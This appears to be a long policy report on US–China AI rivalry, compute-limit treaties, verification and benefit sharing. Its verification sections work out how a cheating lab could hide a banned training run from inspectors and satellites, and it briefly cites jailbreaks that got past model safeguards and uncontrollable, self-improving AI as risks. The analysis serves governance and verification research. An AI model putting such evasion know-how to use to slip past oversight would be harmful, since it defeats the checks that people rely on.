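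A better argument is that each side suspects the other's calls for AI safety are meant to hold it back. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and said a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, but he also said the United States should slow China's progress and keep its chip restrictions. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Trump suspects that regulating American AI would help China overtake the United States.

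The Chinese objection makes sense in the example. If a shared limit would keep China in second place, it might be worth 3.5 to Beijing instead of 4. China would then have to be two-thirds sure, rather than half sure, that the United States would keep its side. If the limit were worth only 3, China would have no reason to accept it on trust. An American proposal that combines a limit with tighter chip controls is therefore harder for Beijing to accept.

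Amodei's supporters can reply that a lead gives American labs room to slow down. But the same lead may make the country that is behind more reckless, as the title of the race experiment suggests. Chip controls could therefore make American labs more careful and Chinese labs less so. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger.

The fear of losing also reinforces itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. Chinese state media reject the term "race". Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), for instance, asks whether the two powers can compete without trying to dominate each other. But China also plans to lead in AI, and American officials will probably judge it by those plans rather than by the terms it uses.

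Some of this rivalry comes from aims the United States and China share. CSET notes that both governments' AI action plans call for open models, partly to win influence abroad. If a rule delayed the release of powerful open models, each government would therefore want to be sure that it didn't lose customers to the other. The rule would be easier to negotiate if only one of them wanted those customers.

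### The case that they need not

A limit on frontier training can work if only a few governments agree to it, because nearly all frontier labs are in the United States and China. Brazil and Vietnam don't have to share Washington's priorities for this. Their views matter more for rules on using AI, and for keeping a limit in place if companies try to move their data centres abroad. The wide differences across the Global South are therefore a weaker objection to a limit than they first seem.

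Nobody gains from losing control of AI, either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists three dangers: the United States might lose the race, it might provoke a war that could turn nuclear, or AI itself might win. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, while the third is newer. Chinese and American officials could disagree about the first danger and still both want to avoid the other two.

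A common interest gives negotiators a place to start, but it isn't enough to produce an agreement. The states in the two-state example can share an interest and still race. Before the September summit, Samm Sacks, now at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi didn't need a formal agreement and could make political space "by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries". They did roughly that a week later by agreeing to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, also saw a growing need for cooperation.

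The weakest point in the optimists' case is that it depends on both leaders believing the danger is real at the same time. A serious accident could convince them, and so could evidence that both sides trust. Joint scientific work is therefore more useful than its modest results suggest, because better evidence can persuade sceptics in a way that promises of good behaviour can't. The research could also show that the danger is smaller than many researchers fear, which would make a strict limit harder to justify.

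### If there is no agreement

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on slowing AI down. They take its potential seriously and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that society will change only as fast as people and organisations can adapt, and expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad set of defences, with more attention to resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They also want to reform institutions so they keep serving their purpose as AI spreads.

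Their article announces a new research organisation, so it describes their outlook more than it tests it. Still, their approach has one big advantage over a treaty, because a government can begin without anyone else's consent. It can repair old software in hospitals and train staff to work through an outage, whether the attacker uses an American or a Chinese model.

Resilience wouldn't necessarily make a limit easier to agree on, and a country that feels well protected may see less need for a treaty. In the first example, suppose better defences add half a point to a state's result whenever the other state races. The state is better off, but it still limits only when p is above 1/2, because the defences help it equally whether it limits or races. If the defences also make its own racing safer, so that racing alone is worth 3.5, it limits only when p is above 2/3.

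Governments should build these defences anyway, because they reduce the harm if talks fail. They work best against dangers that leave time to respond, such as fraud and most cyberattacks, and would protect less well against an AI system that nobody can shut down. They also suit many governments in the Global South, which already link safety to institutions that can handle problems. But the poorest of these countries have the oldest software and the fewest people to repair it, so they would need outside help to build them.

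## Could limits on AI capability be verified and enforced?

Two governments that distrust each other might still accept a limit if each could catch the other cheating. They could often detect the largest training runs, which need tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town. Smaller runs are much easier to hide, and better algorithms and data let them produce more capable models every year.

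### Four things a treaty could limit

Most proposals limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Bengio and colleagues think the largest training runs have now passed 10^26 operations. A lab can calculate the number before training starts, so a limit can stop a dangerous model before anyone builds it. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. A ceiling would block harmless models that exceed it, and it would miss abilities that a model gains after training, for example when the lab gives it more time to reason about each problem. Supporters also disagree about where to set the ceiling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for limiting AI or checking such limits. Four name a ceiling, and the highest is a thousand times the lowest.

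A treaty could instead limit the size of chip clusters, which inspectors could check by counting chips, without finding out what the chips were doing. Two of the eight proposals would cap a cluster at the equivalent of roughly 10,000 or 100,000 H100s. This would catch a lab that trained quickly on one large cluster, but not one that trained for a year on a smaller cluster or linked many small ones.

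A limit on tested abilities comes closest to targeting what governments fear. It might forbid any model that can break into a power grid on its own, however little compute was used to train it. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so by the time one fails the test, the lab already has a dangerous model on its computers that a thief could copy.

Finally, a treaty could forbid labs from automating AI research, meaning that AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. This would target the most likely cause of a sudden jump in capability, but it is the hardest of the four limits to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident only if they watched virtually every relevant cluster. A lab might also do the forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then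 use the results in a permitted run. It is also unclear what counts as automated research. If an engineer approves an AI system's experiments once a day, officials could argue for months about whether a human is still doing the research.

### How many chips would a banned run need?

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 10^26 operations or more, and a lab decides to cheat. Each of its chips can do 10^15 operations a second, about as many as an H100, but achieves only 40% of that in practice. In 100 days one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so the lab needs about 29,000 chips.

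Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so the lab would use about 29 megawatts, about as much as 29,000 American homes. Its electricity supplier would notice, but might not know what the power was for, because cryptocurrency mines and metal smelters also run day and night.

Foreign governments could look for the site by satellite. A data centre of this size usually has cooling towers or large chillers, which would be odd on an ordinary building just as big. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. At one megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a cluster of 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

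The lab could stay under the 10-megawatt line by training for a year instead of 100 days, which would require only about 7,900 chips. It could also split the work among three sites, if it could train well over long-distance links. A government that helped the lab could disguise the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a site near the top of that range would be hard to hide.

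Improvements in efficiency make it easier every year to hide a training run. The table shows how many chips the lab would need to train an equally capable model in the same 100 days.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 29,000 | 14,500 | 7,200 |
| 3 times | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 |
| 10 times | 29,000 | 2,900 | 290 |
| 50 times | 29,000 | 580 | 12 |

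Treaty proposals have often assumed a threefold gain each year, which would take the lab just under the 10-megawatt line in one year. That now looks too slow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. At tenfold, the lab could fit its cluster into three shipping containers within two years.

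Nobody should trust any of these rates very far. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets a median of about ten from a method that its own researchers consider quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest of these estimates. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and a high rate strengthens its case for acting soon.)

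A compute limit might itself slow these gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In its experiments, a modern model design was about six times as efficient as an older one in a tiny run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A lab that could do only small runs would miss most of that benefit. But negotiators would be unwise to count on this effect. The paper projects its results to runs about 100,000 times larger than its biggest experiments, and Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

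Faster progress in training efficiency also means that a lab might not need to cheat. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a legal run of 10^25 operations next year would produce a model as capable as one that takes a banned run of 10^26 today. A treaty would therefore have to keep lowering its ceiling or restrict research into efficiency. Otherwise, it would only delay the models it was meant to prevent.

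### How inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and that no large-scale computing has gone undeclared. A cheat will evade whichever check is weaker, so perfect monitors in every known data centre would do little to reveal a hidden one.

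They propose six layers of checking, which appear in the table below the two methods that most treaty proposals start with, registers and inspections.

| Method | What it does | Ready today? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Records who owns each chip and where it is | Partly, from sales and company records |
| On-site inspection | Lets inspectors count chips and look for tampering | Yes, where governments allow it |
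| Security features in chips | Make the chip keep a record of what it runs | Basic versions only |
| Network taps | Record the data that chips send each other | No |
| Power meters and other sensors | Show how hard the chips are working | Not in a form that rivals could trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Protect staff who report cheating | Yes |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Yes |
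| National intelligence | Uses spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Yes |

The methods that are ready depend mostly on people, and nobody knows how well they would work. They might fail, for example, if a secret project employed a few hundred loyal engineers whose families live under the same government. Technical methods could make verification much more certain, but Baker and colleagues expect cheats to evade them until researchers have solved a long list of engineering problems.

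The technical layers would work best together. Suppose a data centre declares that it spent March answering customers' questions with an existing model. Inspectors pick a random sample of the declared work and repeat it on a small cluster that both governments trust. If the results match, the declaration is probably true, but it may be incomplete. To check for undeclared work, the inspectors read the power meters. If the readings suggest that 10,000 chips were busy and the declared work accounts for only 7,000, the owner has to explain what the other 3,000 were doing. In principle, the inspectors would never need to take away the model or the customers' data.

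Registers would be easier to set up for new chips than for old ones, because so few companies supply the industry. Only one, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, although they would need access to China's own chip factories too. Epoch AI has traced which companies own 15.7 million of the roughly 20 million advanced chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. Those chips would be enough for more than 30 of the banned runs in the example, but only if they aren't scattered among many owners.

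Inspections have the strongest precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data-centre inspections as possible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which would be needed if an owner were actively deceiving inspectors, are not yet feasible.

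Governments could test some verification methods before they agree on any treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls as a trial. For example, a trusted server could send a chip a message and time the reply. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The American government could use this to check whether a chip licensed for export to Malaysia was still there, and the same method could later support a treaty.

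No single layer of verification has to be perfect. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a secret project, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 87.5%. The layers may not fail independently, though, because a government that can frighten whistleblowers can also coach the staff whom inspectors interview.

### The MIRI draft treaty

The most detailed design is a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the size of the run in the example. DeepSeek used about three times that amount for its V3 model in 2024, so the limit is well below what labs already use. A lab that wanted to use more than 10^22 operations would have to show its code and data to inspectors and get written approval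 from both the Americans and the Chinese.

Any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen chips would take about two years to reach the banned level, so the researchers are fairly comfortable exempting smaller clusters. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised AI for work such as medical diagnosis.

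The draft also bans research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and ways to train across scattered sites. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. The MIRI researchers think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff in total.

An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the system by consensus. It could order a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look like an admission of guilt, and each country's intelligence agencies would continue their own checks. Still, suspicion would be weaker grounds for sanctions than finding undeclared chips during an inspection.

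If a country carried on regardless, the others would start with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, including in countries that never signed. Members would promise not to retaliate against such attacks, but a country outside the treaty would not have made that promise and might have nuclear weapons.

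Critics can object that the treaty would sacrifice too much. The researchers concede that it would give up useful AI and America's lead, but they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify this. Only governments that believe the risk is around that high will find this persuasive. Critics can also object that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. The researchers answer that superintelligence in the hands of one company would concentrate power far more. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but much less so if it is decades away.

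Another objection is that governments should wait until the danger is clearer. The researchers reply that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would also have to control every cluster that could run it. *The Closing Window*, by one of the same researchers, adds that some delays do permanent damage. It rates a country's refusal to accept inspectors as reversible, but efficiency gains and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

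The treaty's weakest part is its ban on research, which the rest of the treaty relies on. The draft assumes that without such a ban, training efficiency would triple every year. If it would instead grow tenfold every year, after two years a permitted training run of 10^24 operations would match a run of 10^26 today. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can tell whether a dozen people with ordinary computers have found a better training method.

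### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state trying to dominate the others through superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this expectation can hold every state back even if none has agreed to limits. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" that discourages nuclear attack.

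The sabotage would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. The clearest trigger would be a large number of AI systems developing the next generation without human help. If American spies discovered such a project in China, Washington might demand that Beijing stop it, then secretly corrupt the lab's files, and only later threaten to attack the data centre. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) recommends that states discuss these steps in advance and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals take it as a step towards war.

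Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, because progress comes in small steps and no single step seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on US infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the line is. But a power grid failure would be obvious, whereas a lab could automate its research without any outward sign. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the difficulty of detecting such progress its main objection.

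Enforcement also depends on how fast AI advances. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, argues that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. If they are wrong, the threat would have to apply to much earlier and more ordinary work, which would make it harder to justify.

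The threat may also not be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China would risk nuclear war by attacking an American data centre, and might prefer to risk American domination. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, argue that a state would lose its project whether it stopped or was sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. They explain how sabotage could delay a determined state, but not why that state would give up.

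Better security at AI labs could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if labs became secure against hackers and saboteurs, the only threat left would be a missile attack. But labs still have good reasons to improve their security, because a lab that leaves itself open to American or Chinese agents is also easier for criminals to steal from.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most of these dangers come from the race and would exist without their proposal. They are right that states can already sabotage each other's labs. They also hope that fear of sabotage will push rivals towards inspections, because each would rather see what the other is doing than guess.

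The two designs therefore overlap. MIRI's draft ultimately allows sabotage, and the supporters of sabotage want verification. The treaty is safer because it defines a violation in advance and requires inspections before any attack, whereas under a policy of sabotage, spies who misread a harmless project could start a war. But sabotage is more likely, because it needs no agreement, while the treaty needs the consent of two governments that haven't yet named contacts for reporting an accident.

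### What open weights do to a limit

Neither design can do much about a model once its weights are public. A lab may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but *The Closing Window* notes that a few are enough to run it. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold such a model. Sabotage doesn't help either, because there is no longer a single data centre to attack.

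MIRI's draft lets people keep using models that are already public and restricts only large-scale retraining. Any limit meant to keep a dangerous ability from spreading has to take effect before a model with that ability is released.

Open models can also weaken a limit on training compute, because a lab can use a strong model to teach a new one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. If the same saving were possible at the frontier, a lab that would otherwise need 29,000 chips would need fewer than 900. A small model from years ago may be a poor guide to frontier models, but even a much smaller saving would help a lab trying to stay under 10 megawatts.

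Developers can build safeguards into a model before they release it, but the evidence that these safeguards last is weak. The MIRI researchers cite several studies in which carefully worded requests got past the safeguards of leading models. When this happened to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could switch the model off and bring it back with a better filter. The developer of an open model can't do that, and users can remove its safeguards. Tests before an open model's release should therefore measure what it can do without them.

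A strict rule would also harm safety in some ways. Anyone with enough chips can examine an open model without asking its developer, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Open models help defenders too. A power company in Nairobi can use one to look for flaws in its own software, even if Washington has cut foreigners off from the best closed models.

The MIRI researchers reply that attackers may get ahead while defenders are still making repairs, and that some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be too hard to defend against. This suggests that the rules should depend on the danger. If a model is good at finding software flaws, delaying publication of its weights lets defenders use it first, and publishing them later may do more good than harm. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a few months' delay would not give hospitals a defence, so the developer should not publish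 the weights.

Governments would have little time to set limits on a capability after the first warning, because the best open models are only about four months behind closed ones. The limits would also have to cover every developer near the frontier, whether in China, the United States or Europe, because a single open release is enough to spread the capability everywhere.

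## What bargain could countries without frontier labs strike?

A limit that only the United States and China observed would not last long. A lab could move its training to a data centre in Abu Dhabi, or a company in Paris could publish the kind of model the two powers had agreed not to build. Other countries would have to accept limits too, though most want more AI. The obvious trade is for their governments to accept rules on the most dangerous systems in return for help using the safe ones. Two treaties, one on nuclear weapons and one on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, have tried something similar.

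### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return they keep the right to civil nuclear technology, and members that are able to share equipment and knowledge promise to do so. Every member also promises to negotiate "in good faith" towards nuclear disarmament.

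The countries without nuclear weapons had to push for that last promise. When the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical treaty drafts in August 1967, disarmament appeared only in the preamble. Mexico and others pressed for a separate article on disarmament and got one.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them today. American security guarantees to allies such as West Germany and Japan are part of the reason the number stayed lower. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

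The usual complaint is that the five nuclear states did not keep their side of the bargain. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but all five are modernising their arsenals. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. In 1995 the members made the NPT permanent, so countries without bombs can no longer threaten to let it lapse. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

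The promised help has been modest. The IAEA's technical cooperation fund, which supports cancer treatment and farming as well as power, has a target of a little under €100 million a year, and contributions are voluntary. In 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to sell civil nuclear technology to India, which had built bombs outside the treaty. Treaty members that had given up the bomb to get such technology could fairly question whether they had gained anything by it.

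*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the NPT and the IAEA one of the strongest precedents for AI because they combine legal promises with independent checks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the criticism that the nuclear regime and its possible AI equivalents can deepen global inequality by creating a club of advanced states. Both points are fair, since inspectors check that countries without bombs keep their promise not to build them, but the nuclear states' promise to disarm has no deadline, no measure of progress and no penalty.

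### The ozone bargain

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, restricted CFCs and similar chemicals, which were common in refrigerators and spray cans. It first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As evidence of harm grew, members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 1996. Developing countries that used little per person had until 2010.

The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. Later bans covered CFC exports to non-members and some products containing CFCs. A country outside the treaty could escape the bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits. A government that refused to join therefore lost trade and gained little freedom for its factories.

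China and India still held back from joining, because they would have had to pay for substitutes to solve a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. In London in 1990 the members agreed on a fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. Both joined within two years. The fund pays only the extra cost of switching, so a refrigerator maker can claim for converting its production line but not for building a new factory. Rich and developing countries have seven seats each on its governing committee, and a decision needs a majority in each group.

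Rich countries have put more than $4 billion into the Montreal Protocol's fund since 1991, and its budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it originally set out to control. UN scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over the Antarctic by about 2066. There was some cheating. In 2018 researchers noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the authorities acted.

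The ozone treaty worked better than the nuclear one partly because rich countries had to go first and anyone could measure whether they had. Ozone depletion was also an easier problem, since a few companies made most CFCs and found substitutes fairly quickly.

### Where AI differs

Unlike nuclear warheads, frontier models belong to companies rather than governments. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models, but to promise them access for the next ten years, it would have to pay Anthropic or pass a law.

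AI models are also easy to copy. A government that can download Kimi K3 for free has no reason to accept inspectors in exchange for it. Only things that are still scarce, such as chips, engineers' time, or early access to closed models, can be part of a bargain. If the best open models stay about four months behind the best closed ones, access to last year's closed model won't be worth much.

Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate for AI than for nuclear technology. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares advanced AI to electricity and the steam engine, which people adapted to many kinds of work. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help hospitals fix them or thieves exploit them. The nuclear treaty had a milder version of this problem. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that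 Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The ozone treaty's most popular concession was to give poorer countries extra years to comply, but AI develops too quickly for an AI treaty to do the same. The delay did little harm when those countries' factories were only using up an old chemical. But if a treaty capped training runs and gave developing countries ten more years to comply, labs that wanted to avoid the cap would open subsidiaries there. An AI treaty could give poorer countries longer to set up registers and train inspectors, but the cap would have to apply everywhere from the first day.

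*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a summary of a proposed treaty, points to another difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Nuclear rivals can deter each other for decades, but a state that automates AI research might gain a lead that only grows. If so, nobody could later enforce the leader's promise to share the benefits, so countries that limit themselves now should ask for compensation up front.

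### What could be shared, and who would pay

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's benefits. It distinguishes three things that countries or companies could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. The table divides access into two kinds and adds who might pay and what a party would lose by breaking the agreement.

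| What is shared | Example | Who might pay | What a cheat would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Chips and training for a university | Rich governments | New chips and repairs, but not skills |
| Access online | Cheap use of a closed model in hospitals | Labs, or governments that buy for others | Everything, within a day |
| Open weights | A free medical model | The developer | Nothing |
| Money | Part of the tax on AI profits | Taxpayers or shareholders | Future payments |

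The benefits that are easiest to withdraw from a country that breaks the agreement also make countries that comply most dependent on the provider. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country with frontier labs could break its promise after others had come to rely on it, or threaten to do so to force unrelated concessions. Help can also come with restrictive conditions. Dennis and colleagues cite technology projects under the Kyoto climate agreement in which patent clauses made it hard for recipients to adapt what they had received.

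One partial remedy, modeled on the ozone fund, would be to let a committee with equal seats for suppliers and recipients decide who had cheated. Washington would then have no right under the agreement to cut off a clinic in Senegal over a tariff dispute, but it could still do so in practice as long as the model ran on American computers.

The cost looks manageable beside what the industry spends. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects five American companies to make over $700 billion in capital investments this year, mostly for AI. A 1% levy on that would raise $7 billion, about 22 times the ozone fund's yearly budget. This comes to about $1.27 for each of the roughly 5.5 billion people in the Global South, enough to buy each person about 200,000 words of output from GLM-5.2 at its 1 December price. But many of them lack electricity and internet connections, which this sum would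 not cover, so a fund might do more good by spending on those first.

Nobody has agreed to such a levy, and Congress would have to approve an American one. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk projects, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development, while governments discuss the rest. They also ask whether benefit sharing is needed, since markets may spread AI quickly without it. That objection is strong for chatbots, because the leading ones are already on sale in most countries, but much weaker for a restricted model such as Mythos 5.

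Sharing can also make AI more dangerous. It may put harmful abilities in more hands, and giving technology to a country that is behind may tempt it into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing money and finished applications is safer than sharing chips or training methods. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) also aims to balance access with safety, with particular attention to countries that current AI development leaves out.

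Other proposals rely more on exclusion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would keep the most advanced chips from states that did not join. Under a scheme discussed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a state could be certified only if it restricted trade in AI products with uncertified states. The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would deny AI chips to countries outside the treaty. These plans resemble the ozone trade bans, but they offer less to a country that already has no chips.

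A strict bargain would also be unfair, because it would give the least help to the countries that need it most. South Korea or the United Arab Emirates could demand a lot in return for restraint, because they might one day build a frontier model. Malawi could not build one with or without an agreement, so its promise would be worth almost nothing to Washington.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh avoid this by arguing that everyone is morally entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it. They contrast a family of London surgeons, who kept obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations while women and babies died, with Volvo, which let its competitors use the modern seat belt for free. One of their five arguments rests on human rights, and they concede that it may no longer apply once people's basic needs are met. They give governments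 a moral reason to help Malawi, but they leave open how to deliver the benefits and offer no way to make governments do so.

### Who has leverage over the leaders?

Some middle powers could stall the whole AI industry, because the best AI chips depend on ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan and memory makers in South Korea. Japan is also strong in chip materials and production equipment. If these governments agreed to supply only countries that accepted a compute limit, neither the United States nor China could keep expanding its data centres for long.

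The countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment are unlikely to use that position to pressure the United States. Taiwan relies on American weapons, and American troops are stationed in Japan and South Korea. The Netherlands has kept ASML's best machines out of China, but it did so at Washington's request. American export rules also cover much of the chipmaking equipment made abroad. Brookings argues that middle powers should not use these positions to apply pressure at all, because that would invite a confrontation. It expects mutual dependence to restrain both sides.

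A Dutch case supports this caution. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. A country that is strong in one part of the supply chain is usually weak in several others, and its opponent can choose which of them to target. A group of countries would be harder to punish, but only if its members agreed in advance to share the losses.

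The European Union has a different kind of leverage, because it can set conditions for selling to about 450 million people. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It can also demand that a company restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the European market.

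These powers go well beyond the voluntary reviews in the United States, and they cover both American and Chinese models. But the Act doesn't cap training, and a lab can avoid it by not selling in Europe. Meta kept some of its Llama models out of the EU in 2024, complaining of unpredictable rules. The law also has little power over a model that a lab uses only for its own research in California, which might be the most dangerous kind. Brookings agrees that access to the European market has changed how American companies behave, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management".

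Minerals give most countries less leverage than they hope. China has used them most successfully. It tightened its controls on rare earths in October 2025, and within weeks the United States had suspended a new rule that extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China had this leverage because it refines most of the world's rare earths, and no country in the Global South has comparable control over any input to AI. Indonesia attracted smelters, many of them Chinese-financed, by banning exports of raw nickel ore in 2020. A similar policy would be more likely to bring a country investment than influence over frontier models.

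Energy and land give countries even less bargaining power, because a data centre can usually be built somewhere else. But countries with suitable sites could help enforce a treaty. If Malaysia, Brazil and the Emirates refused to host large clusters whose owners would not declare them, a lab that wanted to evade a limit would have far fewer places to go. Some countries are also trying to become harder to replace. Bennett School (2026) describes Vietnam's plan to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years.

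### What middle powers have tried so far

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, did much to popularise the idea of a middle-power coalition with a speech at Davos in January 2026. William Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, quotes Carney's advice to build coalitions issue by issue. Emerson (2026), in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, argues that such a coalition cannot succeed unless the EU and its members play a major part. In April Britain said that it would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, but that this would not weaken its ties with Washington (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). By July middle powers were realising that access to American technology might be less stable than they had assumed, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and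 tech policy* (2026).

One proposal is for countries without frontier labs to build frontier AI themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Paris Peace Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that "AI bridge powers" could develop a competitive model by pooling their computing power, talent and data. It cites the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

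Money is the main obstacle to a shared lab. Brookings estimates that even a narrower effort on robots and industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the likely European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. Hardware is another obstacle. Noetra, a Japanese project backed by 44 companies and organisations, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it will still depend on American permission. A shared lab would strengthen its members' position in negotiations, but it would also add another competitor to the AI race.

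*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty that relies on pressure instead. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with non-members. If a non-member pursued more dangerous research, members would jointly impose sanctions, then embargoes and finally economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence. The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population.

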